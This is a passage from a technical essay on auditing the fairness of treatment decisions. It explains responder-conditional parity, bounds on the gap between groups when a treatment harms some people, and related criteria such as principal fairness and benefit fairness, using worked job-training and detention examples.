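t_a = (P(Y = 1 | A = a) − m0) / (m1 − m0),

where P(Y = 1 | A = a) is the success rate that the group actually had, and m0 and m1 are that group's success rates if none or all of its members had been treated. To see why, note that under monotonicity the people who succeed are those who would have succeeded anyway, a share m0, plus the responders who got the treatment. The actual success rate minus m0 is therefore the share of treated responders, and m1 − m0 is the share of all responders. The ratio is again the gain delivered divided by the gain attainable.

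If the office adopted the policy in Example 2, 50 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B would end up in work. With m0 = 20 percent and m1 = 60 percent in each group, the formula gives 75 and 62.5 percent, as before. But the office could not estimate m0 and m1 from its own records, because it would have trained everyone in the upper halves and nobody in the lower halves. It would never learn how the upper halves fare without the course. An auditor would need data from an earlier trial or from a period when similar people received different decisions.

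Imai and Jiang estimate m0 and m1 from records of the decisions themselves, adjusting for recorded features and assuming unconfoundedness. This assumption greatly affects what an audit can find. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical records, but 200 are responders, 300 would find work anyway and 500 would not find work either way. Caseworkers interview them and train 400, including 160 of the responders, so the true responder treatment rate is 80 percent. The other 240 places are spread evenly among the non-responders. In the records, 62.5 percent of trained applicants, 35 percent of untrained applicants and 46 percent of all applicants find work. An auditor who uses the first two rates as estimates of m1 and m0 would estimate the responder treatment rate as (46 − 35)/(62.5 − 35), or 40 percent.

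Unconfoundedness implies that responders had the same chance of a place as everyone else with identical records, so their treatment rate is the overall rate among people with those records. This rules out any skill or prejudice that caseworkers exercised in the interview. If caseworkers recognized responders well among younger applicants but no better than chance among older ones, an audit based only on the records would miss the difference.

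With m0 and m1 from a trial, the auditor in this example gets (46 − 30)/(50 − 30), which is the correct 80 percent. The derivation does not require the past decisions to be unconfounded, and Tian and Pearl obtain the number of treated responders in the same way. However, the trial participants must resemble the people in the audit. When no trial is available, an auditor can consider how strong the hidden factors might be and calculate a range. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) does this for treatment rates among people at high risk, who may not be the same people as the responders.

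Combining a trial with past decisions also helps check whether the treatment harms anyone. If it harms nobody, the actual success rate must lie between m0 and m1, as Tian and Pearl point out. In Mueller and Pearl's example, the women pass this test but the men fail it, because 70 percent of the men survive when they choose for themselves and only 49 percent would if all of them took the drug. The formula would give the men a responder treatment rate of (70 − 21)/(49 − 21), or 175 percent. An impossible rate like this shows that the treatment harms some people or that the trial drew on a different population.

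### Estimates from limited data

An auditor has to estimate τ from a finite trial, using features that may interact in complicated ways. Kallus and Zhou used a causal forest, which averages many decision trees that each divide people into subgroups with different treatment effects. They fitted it on half of the data, computed the treatment rates on the other half, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. Using separate halves matters because a flexible model partly fits noise. People it singles out by chance will seem to benefit in the data used to fit it, so a policy based on those estimates would appear to reach more responders than it does if it were evaluated on the same data.

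The numerator of t_a is the average effect for the people the policy selects, and the denominator is the average effect for the whole group, so an auditor can also estimate each with standard methods. In the conference version of their paper, Kallus and Zhou suggest doubly robust estimators, which combine a model of the outcome with a model of who gets treated and remain valid if either model is correct.

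A trial that gives everyone in a group the same chance of treatment allows something simpler. Comey, Eng and Pei (2022), in *Supercompliers*, show how to estimate the average of any trait among people who benefit, provided that the trait was fixed before the trial and the treatment harms nobody. Taking the policy's decision D as the trait, and assuming that people follow their assignment, gives

t_a = (E[DY | T = 1, A = a] − E[DY | T = 0, A = a]) / (P(Y = 1 | T = 1, A = a) − P(Y = 1 | T = 0, A = a)).

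The product DY equals 1 for participants whom the policy would select and who found work. In group A of Example 2, DY equals 1 for 40 percent of the trained and 10 percent of the untrained, a difference of 30 points. The overall employment rate differs by 40 points, so the ratio of the two differences is again 75 percent. This calculation does not require a model of τ, and standard instrumental-variable regression software gives the estimate and its standard error.

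All of these estimators become unstable when few people respond, because they divide by the group's average effect. With 1,000 members of a group in each arm of a trial and employment rates like those in Example 2, the standard error of that effect is about 2 percentage points, which is small compared with an effect of 40 points. In the French job-training trial that Kallus and Zhou analyze, however, the average effect was only 2.3 points. An error of 2 points could then bring the denominator close to zero, and the estimated rate could take almost any value. Comey and colleagues describe this as a weak-instrument problem, for which econometricians have developed special confidence intervals that reflect the uncertainty but do not reduce it. A low responder share also makes the result depend more heavily on monotonicity. If the average effect is 2 points and the treatment harms 2 percent of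 people, then 4 percent are responders, twice the share the formula gives.

### Whether the treatment harms anyone

Monotonicity is a claim about how treatment affects one particular outcome for every person. Kallus's 2019 paper gives several cases in which it seems plausible. Seeing an advertisement should not make anyone less likely to visit a shop, and having to post bail should not make a defendant less likely to return to court. In his medical example, anticoagulants can only make a hemorrhage more likely, but they could raise or lower a stroke patient's chance of survival, so the same drug may satisfy the assumption for one outcome and violate it for another.

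Kallus and Zhou consider monotonicity reasonable for programs that offer an additional benefit, and Comey and colleagues find it quite plausible that training does not reduce later employment. This depends on when employment is measured. If it is measured six months after the start of a four-month course, students have had only two months to look for work, so the course could easily leave some of them without a job they would otherwise have had. That is much less likely by the end of the second year. Comey and colleagues regard health insurance as ambiguous when the outcome is what people pay for care themselves, because insurance saves them money in an emergency but may also encourage them to use more care.

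Trial data can sometimes refute monotonicity. If the treatment harms nobody, τ(x) cannot be negative for any set of features, so a clearly negative effect in some subgroup is enough to reject the assumption. Comey and colleagues built a test on this basis that correctly rejected monotonicity in a well-known example where it fails. Passing the test is only weak evidence for monotonicity, because a treatment that harms some people will still have positive average effects if it helps more people than it harms in every subgroup.

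Chen, Roth and Spiess (2025), in *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population*, examined whether an analyst could do better by asking only about the people who took part in the trial. They study a slightly weaker assumption, that the treatment does not both help some participants and harm others. In principle, the data contain some information about this. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two applicants gets the course. If one would find work with or without the course and the other would not find work in either case, exactly one of them ends up employed. If the course helps one and harms the other, either both end up employed or neither does. An analyst could distinguish these cases by repeating the coin toss many times for the same two people, but in a trial the coin is tossed only once.

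With a single toss per person, statistical tests have almost no power. Chen, Roth and Spiess consider tests that wrongly reject the assumption at most 5 percent of the time. In a trial of 100 people, where the treatment helps at least 5 and harms at least 5, such a test detects the violation at most 5.06 percent of the time, averaged over populations of similar composition. Ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5 percent of the time would work almost as well.

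## Bounds on the disparity when the treatment harms some people

An auditor who can neither confirm nor reject monotonicity can still ask how far a measured gap would move if the assumption were somewhat wrong. Kallus and Zhou answer this by allowing some harm and setting a limit on it. They assume that among people with any given features, in any group, at most a share B are anti-responders:

p10(x) ≤ B.

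Setting B = 0 restores monotonicity, and B = 1 allows any amount of harm. For values in between, the data and the assumption together give a range for each group's responder treatment rate.

The data limit the harm even if the auditor assumes nothing. Since anti-responders succeed without the treatment and fail with it, their share among people with the same features cannot exceed the success rate without treatment or the failure rate with it:

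p10(x) ≤ min{P(Y = 1 | T = 0, X = x), P(Y = 0 | T = 1, X = x)}.

If 97 percent of people with certain features find work after the course, for instance, the course can have kept at most 3 percent of them out of a job. In Example 2, 20 percent of each half would work without the course, and at least 20 percent of each half would be out of work with it. The course can therefore harm at most 20 percent of each half, so raising B above 20 percent has no effect.

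### The highest and lowest responder treatment rates

A trial fixes τ = p01 − p10, so each anti-responder implies one more responder with the same features than τ alone would suggest. The true share of responders is τ + p10, and the exact responder treatment rate is

t_a = E[(τ + p10)D | A = a] / E[τ + p10 | A = a].

When p10 = 0, this is the formula under monotonicity. Otherwise, the rate also depends on whether the policy treats the hidden responders. Those it treats add equally to the numerator and the denominator, which raises the rate, while those it doesn't treat add only to the denominator, which lowers it. The rate is therefore highest when harm is at its upper limit among the people the policy selects and absent among everyone else, and lowest in the opposite case.

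Let c(x) be the smaller of B and the cap from the data. Kallus and Zhou's closed-form bounds are then

highest t_a = E[(τ + c)D | A = a] / (E[(τ + c)D | A = a] + E[τ(1 − D) | A = a]),

lowest t_a = E[τD | A = a] / (E[τD | A = a] + E[(τ + c)(1 − D) | A = a]).

The policy does the most harm in the population where it treats the largest share of responders, because all the anti-responders are also among the people it treats. It harms nobody in the population where that share is smallest.

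Kallus and Zhou prove that these bounds are sharp: for every value in the range, and none outside it, some population has that responder treatment rate, respects the limit B and would produce exactly the same data. No analysis of the same data could therefore narrow the range without a further assumption. This result assumes unlimited data, and estimates of both ends from a real trial also have sampling error.

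The formulas need a correction where the expected benefit is negative. If employment is 30 percent without the course and 25 percent with it, the course must harm at least 5 percent of these people, but Kallus and Zhou's set of possibilities still includes zero harm. Suppose B is 10 percent and a group of 1,000 has two equal halves. The expected benefit is 20 percent in the half that the office trains and −5 percent in the other. The formula for the highest rate wrongly counts −25 responders in the untrained half and gives (100 + 50)/(150 − 25), or 120 percent. If the auditor requires at least 5 percent harm in that half, the range is 80 to 100 percent.

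### Bounds on the gap in Example 2

All expected benefits in Example 2 are positive, so the formulas apply as they stand. Under monotonicity, group A has 300 responders in the half that the office trains and 100 in the other, and group B has 250 and 150. If the course may harm up to 5 percent of each half of 500 people, each half may contain up to 25 more responders. The bounds are then

- group A: highest 325/(325 + 100) = 76.5%, lowest 300/(300 + 125) = 70.6%
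- group B: highest 275/(275 + 150) = 64.7%, lowest 250/(250 + 175) = 58.8%.

Harm can vary independently in the two groups, so A's rate may be at its lowest while B's is at its highest. The smallest possible gap is 70.6 − 64.7, or 5.9 percentage points. The largest is 76.5 − 58.8, or 17.6 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. The same steps give the other rows.

| Most harm allowed in any half (B) | Rate in group A | Rate in group B | Gap, A minus B |
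|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 5% | 70.6% to 76.5% | 58.8% to 64.7% | 5.9 to 17.6 points |
| 10% | 66.7% to 77.8% | 55.6% to 66.7% | 0 to 22.2 points |
| 20% (the cap from the data) | 60% to 80% | 50% to 70% | −10 to 30 points |

Kallus and Zhou treat a range that excludes zero as strong evidence of a disparity. They also say that a large value at the far end of the range should concern a responsible decision maker, even if the range includes zero. In Example 2, the range excludes zero as long as the course harms less than 10 percent of every half. At 10 percent, the two groups might have equal rates. If we assume no limit on harm beyond what the data imply, group B's responders might be better served than group A's.

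The rates are equal at B = 10 percent only if the course would harm 50 people in the untrained half of group A and nobody in its trained half. In group B, it would have to harm 50 people in the trained half and nobody in the untrained half. Each group would then have 450 responders, 300 of them trained. Only 5 percent of each group would be anti-responders, but they would reach the 10 percent limit because they would all be in one half. Responder-conditional parity would hold even though the policy harmed 50 people in group B and nobody in group A.

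If harm is instead equally common in all four halves, the gap changes little. With 10 percent harmed everywhere, group A's rate is 350/500 and group B's is 300/500, a gap of 10 points. At the cap of 20 percent, the gap is 8.3 points. The wide ranges in the table come mostly from allowing harm to be distributed differently in the two groups. An auditor who has reason to think that the course harms people in the same way in both groups can defend a much narrower range.

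Kallus and Zhou also offer a more general linear programming method for auditors who want to limit harm in some other way. It accepts any set of linear restrictions within a group, such as a ceiling on the group's overall share of anti-responders. Because the method handles each group separately, a restriction that links the groups, such as equal harm in all four halves, requires its own calculation.

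### Other cut-offs

If the office's budget changes, its 45 percent cut-off must change too, and the gap can change with it. At a cut-off of 55 percent, only group A's upper half gets places, and under monotonicity the gap is 75 points. At 25 percent, both halves of group B get places but group A's lower half does not, so the gap is 25 points in group B's favor. Kallus and Zhou therefore plot the lowest and highest possible gap at every cut-off. With the bound on harm, B, set at 10 percent, the gap at the 25 percent cut-off is between 22.2 and 33.3 points in group B's favor, so harm on that scale could not account for the whole gap.

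The bounds also extend to ROC curves, a standard way to show how well a score separates two classes. For one group, the curve plots the responder treatment rate t_a against the treatment rate among everyone else, f_a, as the cut-off falls. If the curve rises steeply at first, treating the people with the highest scores reaches a much larger share of responders than of everyone else. At the 45 percent cut-off, group A's point under monotonicity is f = 33.3 percent and t = 75 percent.

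If the course may harm some people, each cut-off has a range of possible points. With B at 5 percent, group A's best point at this cut-off is f = 30.4 percent with t = 76.5 percent, and its worst is f = 34.8 percent with t = 70.6 percent. The same pattern of harm produces the best value of both rates, because each hidden responder among the treated also means one fewer non-responder among them. Joining the best points at all cut-offs gives an upper curve, and joining the worst gives a lower one. Kallus and Zhou prove that the area between the two curves, which they call the robust ROC curve, contains every ROC curve compatible with the data and with B.

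Neither edge of this area is necessarily the curve of an actual population. At a strict cut-off, people with middling expected benefit go untreated, and the lower edge corresponds to the case where as many of them as possible are hidden responders. At a lenient cut-off, they are treated, and the lower edge corresponds to the case where none of them are responders. These two cases cannot both hold for the same people, so an auditor can read the area one cut-off at a time but should not treat its lower edge as a forecast of the score's overall performance.

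### Ranking errors between groups

Two groups can have similar ROC curves and still fare very differently, because a single cut-off may correspond to different points on the two curves. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) captures this with the xROC curve, which plots the true positive rate of one group against the false positive rate of the other at the same cut-off. The area under this curve, the xAUC, is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen positive case from the first group above a randomly chosen negative case from the second.

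They developed the measure for ordinary risk scores, using data on 6,167 defendants from the controversy over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They trained their own model to predict who would not reoffend. It looked about equally accurate within each race, ranking a non-reoffender as safer than a violent reoffender 73.7 percent of the time among Black defendants and 70.1 percent among white defendants. But it ranked a white non-reoffender as safer than a Black violent reoffender 81.3 percent of the time, and a Black non-reoffender as safer than a white violent reoffender only 60.4 percent of the time.

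For treatments, the positive cases are responders and the score is expected benefit. In Example 2, A's upper half ranks first, followed by B's two halves and then A's lower half. Under monotonicity, a non-responder from A outranks a responder from B one-third of the time, while a non-responder from B outranks a responder from A one-quarter of the time. This comparison doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it is suitable when several offices with different budgets use the same ranking, or when caseworkers consider the ranking alongside other factors.

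These error rates also become ranges when the treatment may harm people. Kallus and Zhou show that the possible xROC curves fill the area between two extreme curves, as the possible ROC curves do. With B at 10 percent, the first error rate in Example 2 lies between 27.3 and 36.4 percent and the second between 22.2 and 33.3 percent. The ranges overlap, but the second rate can never exceed the first, because both depend on how responders are spread within group A. The two are equal, at 30 percent, only if the course harms 10 percent of each half of A. An auditor who compared only the ranges would wrongly conclude that the ranking might favor either group.

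### Choosing a limit on harm

No trial reveals the right value of B, so it is often more useful to ask how much harm it would take to overturn the finding. In Example 2 the answer is 10 percent. People who know the program can then judge whether a course is likely to keep one person in ten, in some half of a group, from a job they would otherwise have had. They may know, for instance, how long the course keeps people from looking for work, or whether employers are less willing to hire people who took it.

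The average effects of this and similar treatments help in judging how large a value of B is. If every effect in Example 2 were one-twentieth as large, the expected benefits would be 3 and 1 percent in group A and 2.5 and 1.5 percent in group B. The estimated responder treatment rates would still be 75 and 62.5 percent, but the gap could be zero if the treatment harmed just 0.5 percent of a half. In both versions, the tipping point is a quarter of the average effect. A value of B that seems cautious for an intensive program may therefore allow almost no conclusions in an audit of a weak one, such as the French job-training program with its average effect of 2.3 points.

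But the average effect is only a point of comparison, because it can be small even when the treatment does a lot of harm. An auditor who argues that B is at most some fraction of the average effect has to claim that harm is rare compared with benefit, and must base that claim on knowledge of how the treatment works.

### Research on the share of people harmed

In a separate literature, researchers try to bound the share of a whole population that a treatment harms, which is the average of p10(x). If they found a low enough upper bound, an auditor could use it instead of guessing B.

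Kallus (2022) derives sharp bounds on this share, assuming a randomized trial or records that satisfy unconfoundedness and overlap. His upper bound is the average of the cap described above, the smaller of the untreated success rate and the treated failure rate. The bounds on responder treatment rates already use that cap, so his upper bound does not narrow them. His lower bound counts harm of at least −τ(x) wherever the expected benefit is negative, which is the correction that Kallus and Zhou's formulas need. In the French trial, the lower bound stayed above zero after he allowed for sampling error, so the public counseling program must have harmed some job seekers, which violates monotonicity.

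More predictive features would tighten both sets of bounds. In a simulation by Kallus, the bounds on the share of people harmed were 0 and 50 percent when the features did not predict outcomes, and they narrowed toward 25 percent as the features became more predictive.

Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, make the bounds easier to trust but not narrower. They sort trial participants into a few cells, use the counts of successes with and without treatment to bound the harm in each cell, and average the results. Randomization alone makes the counts valid, provided that the analyst chose the cells using other data. The analyst can use a machine-learning model to choose them, and a poor model makes the bounds wider but not incorrect. Liang and Wu prove that four well-chosen cells are enough to reach the sharp bounds that Kallus obtains from the full set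 of features. The approach should carry over to responder treatment rates if the auditor forms separate cells for each group and, within each group, for those the policy would treat and those it would not.

*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) divides harm into indirect harm, which works through an intermediate variable, and direct harm, which does not. If the intermediate variable is the time a person spends looking for work, indirect harm is the harm the course does by reducing that time. The method requires the intermediate variable to be as good as random with respect to the outcome among people with the same features and treatment. A trial that randomizes only the course does not ensure this.

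Yan and colleagues applied their method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to better neighborhoods. The vouchers improved adults' mental health on average, but the estimates imply that they worsened it for 34 to 48 percent of adults, without accounting for sampling error. These figures are high partly because the outcome is a distress scale and even a slight worsening counts as harm. The share of adults harmed through neighborhood poverty could be anywhere from 4 to 94 percent.

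This decomposition cannot narrow the bounds on the gap. The two kinds of harm do not add up to the total, since a person may lose through one path and gain as much through the other. The total cannot exceed their sum, because anyone harmed overall must lose through at least one path, but the sum of their upper bounds is never lower than the upper bound the trial gives directly. The decomposition is more useful for finding out what to fix in a program.

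Stronger assumptions about how the treatment works could narrow the bounds. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (2026), which studies models of patient care, assumes that the first treatment affects the final outcome only through the patient's resulting state. The treatment then cannot harm anyone who would reach the same state without it. For job training, this would mean that the course matters only through, say, the certificate it awards, which is hard to believe if the course also takes months away from the job search. The paper also cautions that an upper bound on harm is the worst case compatible with the data, not evidence that this much harm occurs.

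Assuming that the two potential outcomes are positively associated looks more promising for audits. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) describes this assumption as often reasonable. It means that, among applicants with the same features, those who would find work without the course are at least as likely as the others to find work with it. The share of anti-responders is then at most the untreated success rate times the treated failure rate. In Example 2, this lowers the cap on that share from 20 percent to 4 percent in group A's upper half and 12 percent in its lower half, and to 6 and 10 percent in group B's. With no other limit on harm, group A's rate is at least 300/460, or 65.2 percent, and group B's is at most 280/430, or 65.1 percent. The gap lies between 0.1 and 20.6 points, whereas the data alone allow anything from −10 to 30.

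So the assumption barely rules out equal rates in this example, by a margin of 0.1 points, which is far smaller than the sampling error of any real trial. The assumption could also be false. If a course mainly holds back the applicants who would have found work fastest, those applicants may be less likely than others to have a job when it ends. Wu and Wang report that researchers can avoid assumptions of this kind by combining several experiments, which can identify how often each combination of the two outcomes occurs when both are yes or no. But they warn that the conditions for such methods may be too restrictive in practice.

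## Other fairness criteria that condition on potential outcomes

Whether someone is a responder depends on their outcomes with and without treatment, and no record contains both, so the bounds on a group's responder treatment rate can be very wide. Several related criteria compare treatment rates between groups but condition on something other than being a responder, and some need weaker assumptions.

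| Criterion | People it compares across groups | Can a trial measure it without monotonicity? |
|---|---|---|
| Responder-conditional parity | Those with Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0 | No |
| Principal fairness | Those with the same pair Y(1), Y(0), for all four pairs | No |
| Counterfactual equalized odds | Those with the same Y(0) | Yes |
| Benefit fairness | Those with the same expected benefit, τ(x) | Yes |

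*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two families of fairness criteria. The first, which includes the criteria in this section, concerns the effects of decisions, while the second limits the effects of protected attributes on decisions. Counterfactual fairness is the best-known member of the second family, though its name resembles those of some criteria in the first.

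### Principal fairness

Principal fairness is the name of Imai and Jiang's criterion of equal treatment rates within each of the four types:

P(D = 1 | Y(1), Y(0), A) = P(D = 1 | Y(1), Y(0)).

In their detention example, a judge decides whom to hold before trial, and Y = 1 means the person commits no new crime before the case ends. They invented the following figures, which give the number of people detained out of the total of each type.

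| Type | Commits a new crime | Group A | Group B | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable (responder) | only if released | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 | 50% in both |
| Dangerous (non-responder) | either way | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 | 80% in both |
| Safe (non-responder) | never | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 | 20% in both |
| Backlash (anti-responder) | only if detained | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% in both |
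| Everyone | | 250 of 500 | 220 of 500 | 50% in A, 44% in B |

The judge satisfies principal fairness but detains 30 more people in group A. The judge detains 50 more dangerous and backlash people there, because A has more of them, and 20 fewer preventable and safe people, because A has fewer of those.

Principal fairness implies responder-conditional parity, which is one of its four conditions, but the reverse doesn't hold. If the judge detained 60 percent of the safe people in group A and none in group B, responders in the two groups could still have equal detention rates. Kallus and Zhou's companion measure f would detect that change, but it combines three types into one class. In the table, f is 50 percent in A and 41 percent in B even though the judge detains each type at the same rate in both groups, because dangerous people make up more of that class in A.

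Principal fairness also doesn't require a judge to make good decisions. The judge in this example satisfies it while detaining 80 percent of the dangerous people, whose crimes detention does not stop, and only half of the people whose crimes it would prevent. Choosing whom to detain by lottery would also satisfy the criterion.

An auditor who assumes monotonicity can estimate the rates for the three remaining types. The table violates that assumption, but the formula for past decisions would still give the correct 50 percent for responders in both groups, because the judge detains responders and anti-responders at the same rate.

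To check how much monotonicity matters, Imai and Jiang vary the ratio of anti-responders to responders, ξ, whereas Kallus and Zhou limit the share of anti-responders. If ξ is the same for all features x, the share of responders is τ(x)/(1 − ξ). For a policy that decides from recorded features, the factor 1/(1 − ξ) cancels out of the responder treatment rate. In Example 2, the responder rates would stay at 75 and 62.5 percent if the course harmed one person for every four it helped in each half. The estimated rates for the other types would change. An auditor who varied ξ only in this way would find the same responder treatment rate each time, and might wrongly conclude that harm could not affect it.

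### When principal fairness implies the standard criteria

When each type makes up the same share of every group, principal fairness implies unconditional parity. Imai and Jiang prove that it then also implies two other standard criteria, calibration and accuracy. Calibration here means that the same share of detained people commit new crimes in each group, and likewise for released people. Accuracy is their term for equalized odds for the recorded outcome. It means that among people who committed a new crime, the judge had detained the same share of each group, and likewise among people who did not.

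The judge's decisions in the table violate all three criteria. Of the people detained, 60 percent in group A and 45 percent in group B commit a new crime. Of the people who commit a new crime, the judge had detained 60 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B.

The proof relies on every entry in the court's records being a mixture of types. For instance, the detained people who commit new crimes are the detained dangerous people plus the detained backlash people. The number of each is the size of the type times its detention rate. If both are equal across groups, all the entries match, and so does any rate calculated from them. Under monotonicity, the converse also holds. If each type makes up the same share of every group and all three standard criteria hold, principal fairness must hold, because the records then determine the detention rate of each remaining type.

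Under monotonicity, an auditor can also test whether the shares are equal, because m0 and m1 determine them. Imai and Jiang trace unequal shares to discrimination, using a causal model of arrests. In their model, historical processes such as slavery and Jim Crow laws shaped parents' circumstances, which, along with race, shape a person's own experiences. The historical processes, parents' circumstances and personal experiences all affect a person's type, while race affects it only indirectly.

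The model implies that type is unrelated to race among people with the same history, family circumstances and experiences. Within such a group, principal fairness would then imply the standard criteria. But this doesn't justify comparing only people who are alike in these ways. If a judge detained everyone from a poor family and released everyone else, a comparison among equally poor people would show no disparity, however much poverty differed by race. Imai and Jiang warn about such stand-ins for race. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025), which applies principal fairness to school-track recommendations, likewise treats whether to condition on other features as a question that statistics cannot settle.

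### Counterfactual equalized odds

A different approach conditions only on Y(0), the outcome without treatment. It comes from work on risk prediction tools, which developers often train on outcomes that past interventions have already changed. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tutor who helps every student who attends pass, but only boys attend because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor then appears to make more false predictions of failure for boys, because some of the boys it flags get tutoring and pass.

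They found the same problem in data on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A model trained on recorded outcomes flagged just over half of the cases in which officials later removed the child from home. A model that predicted the risk if no investigation took place flagged 73 percent. But this better model looked racially biased when judged by recorded outcomes, because officials had intervened more often in Black families, which lowered those families' recorded risk.

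To avoid such errors, Coston and colleagues define fairness in terms of the untreated outcome. Applied to decisions, counterfactual equalized odds requires

P(D = 1 | Y(0), A) = P(D = 1 | Y(0)).

Among people who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 190 of 290 in group A (66 percent) and 160 of 260 in group B (62 percent), so the detention table fails this test. The rates differ because each combines preventable and dangerous people, and group A has more dangerous people, whom the judge detains more often.

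Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, provide terms that help to separate the two. The opportunity rate is the share of people in need, with Y(0) = 0, who get the treatment. The intervention strength, s_a, is the share of people in need whom the treatment would help, who are the responders. If n_a is the treatment rate among people in need whom it cannot help, then

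opportunity rate = s_a·t_a + (1 − s_a)·n_a.

Imai and Jiang prove that principal fairness implies counterfactual equalized odds if, among people with the same Y(0), the outcome under treatment is unrelated to group membership. For people in need, this condition means that intervention strength is equal across groups. In the detention table, the strength is 48 percent in A and 62 percent in B.

Even with equal strengths, an audit of opportunity rates can miss a disparity among responders. In Example 2, 80 percent of every half would be out of work without the course. The office trains one half of each group, so it reaches 50 percent of the people in need in both, and counterfactual equalized odds holds exactly. Under monotonicity, half of the people in need are responders in each group. The office trains 75 percent of responders in A and 62.5 percent in B, but the opportunity rates are equal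 because it also trains 25 percent of the people in need whom it cannot help in A and 37.5 percent in B.

The two approaches agree about people in need if the treatment always works. If nobody could commit a crime while detained, everyone who would offend if released would be a responder. But Imai and Jiang report that some people in their data committed new crimes while detained.

Counterfactual equalized odds is easier to use in practice because it never requires knowing both outcomes for one person. It also fits agencies with a duty to respond to need. Mishler and colleagues point out that a child welfare worker must investigate if a child seems to be in danger, regardless of the chance that an intervention will succeed. For a training course with limited places and no such duty, there is less reason to count people it cannot help.

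Recorded outcomes are a poor substitute for Y(0) even when a tool's recorded error rates are equal across groups. Mishler and colleagues simulate a school district where 40 percent of minority students and 20 percent of majority students would fail without a tutor. In the past, 60 percent of the minority students in need and 40 percent of the majority students in need got one. They consider a tool that flags 80 percent of the students who failed and 10 percent of those who passed, in both groups. If tutoring always works, their assumptions imply that the tool would flag only 38 percent of the minority students who need a tutor, against 52 percent of the majority students who do, because more of the minority students in need were tutored and so recorded as passing. If the district then tutored exactly the students flagged, the share of minority students in need who get a tutor would fall from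 60 percent to 38 percent.

Nilforoshan and colleagues state the criterion with Y(1) instead. In college admissions, their version compares people who would graduate if admitted. This group includes both people who would graduate only if admitted and people who would otherwise graduate from another college. Anyone who reports that a decision satisfies counterfactual equalized odds therefore needs to say which potential outcome they conditioned on.

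### Benefit fairness

Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, object that decision-makers cannot see types at all. Their criterion, benefit fairness, compares people by expected benefit, which a decision-maker can estimate:

P(D = 1 | τ(X) = δ, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | τ(X) = δ, A = 1) for every δ.

An agency satisfies benefit fairness if it ranks people by τ(x), fills its places from the top and breaks ties by a lottery with the same odds in each group. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that no other policy with the same budget achieves better outcomes on average. Benefit fairness therefore doesn't require worse average outcomes, though equalizing treatment rates among responders may.

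They illustrate the conflict with an example about cancer surgery. Illness severity, W, runs from 0 to 1, and surgery raises a patient's chance of surviving two years by W/3, regardless of sex. Clinicians can operate on only half of all patients, and they choose those with W above one half. Women in the example tend to have milder illness, so 75 percent of men and 25 percent of women get surgery. Among patients whom surgery would save, seven-eighths of the men but only half of the women get it, because more of these women have low severity scores.

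To reach equal shares with the same number of operations, the clinicians would need cut-offs of about 0.65 for men and 0.35 for women. They would then refuse surgery to a man at 0.6 but operate on a woman at 0.4, who was less likely to benefit, and fewer patients would survive overall. Clinicians who decline to do this are hard to fault when severity is the best information they can get.

Benefit fairness is much too weak, however, if that information is poor or the groups hardly overlap. In Example 2, no two people from different groups have the same expected benefit, so the office could train everyone in A and nobody in B without violating the criterion. Benefit fairness also takes the features as given, even when the agency could have collected more informative ones for group B. Plecko and Bareinboim describe it as a minimal requirement.

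They prove that benefit fairness implies unconditional parity if expected benefit has the same distribution in both groups. If monotonicity also holds, benefit fairness implies responder-conditional parity too, because each level of expected benefit contains the same share of each group's responders.

The criterion can also reveal disparities in existing decisions. Using records of 50,827 intensive-care patients in Boston, Plecko and Bareinboim estimated how much mechanical ventilation would improve each patient's oxygen levels. They ranked the patients by this estimate and divided them into ten equal groups. In every group, doctors were less likely to ventilate women than men. This finding assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' oxygen levels, but it does not depend on monotonicity.

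### Changing the protected attribute

All of these criteria take a person's outcomes as given, even if past discrimination shaped them. Imai and Jiang acknowledge that principal fairness can inherit historical bias in this way. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a city where police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily, so their residents have more arrests on record although they break the law no more often than others. A court that used arrests as its outcome could count one person as dangerous and another as safe when both would behave the same way.

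Their own criterion makes the protected attribute the cause and the decision the outcome. Let D(a) be the decision that a person would get if they belonged to group a. Counterfactual fairness requires

P(D(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(D(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

for any other group a′, where anything that group membership influences changes along with it. Suppose that aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and that members of one race also prefer them but have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars violates the criterion, because a driver of another race might have bought a different car and paid less.

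Imai and Jiang show that neither counterfactual fairness nor principal fairness implies the other, even if every type is equally common in both groups. In their example, a score is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and people with higher scores are more likely to belong to group 1, but group membership does not affect the score. One rule treats members of group 0 who score at least 0.4 and members of group 1 who score at least 0.8. It satisfies principal fairness because it treats 36 percent of every type in both groups, but it is not counterfactually fair because a person with a score of 0.6 would be treated only if they belonged to group 0. A second rule, which treats everyone who scores at least 0.4, is counterfactually fair but treats 84 percent of every type in group 1 and 36 percent in group 0.

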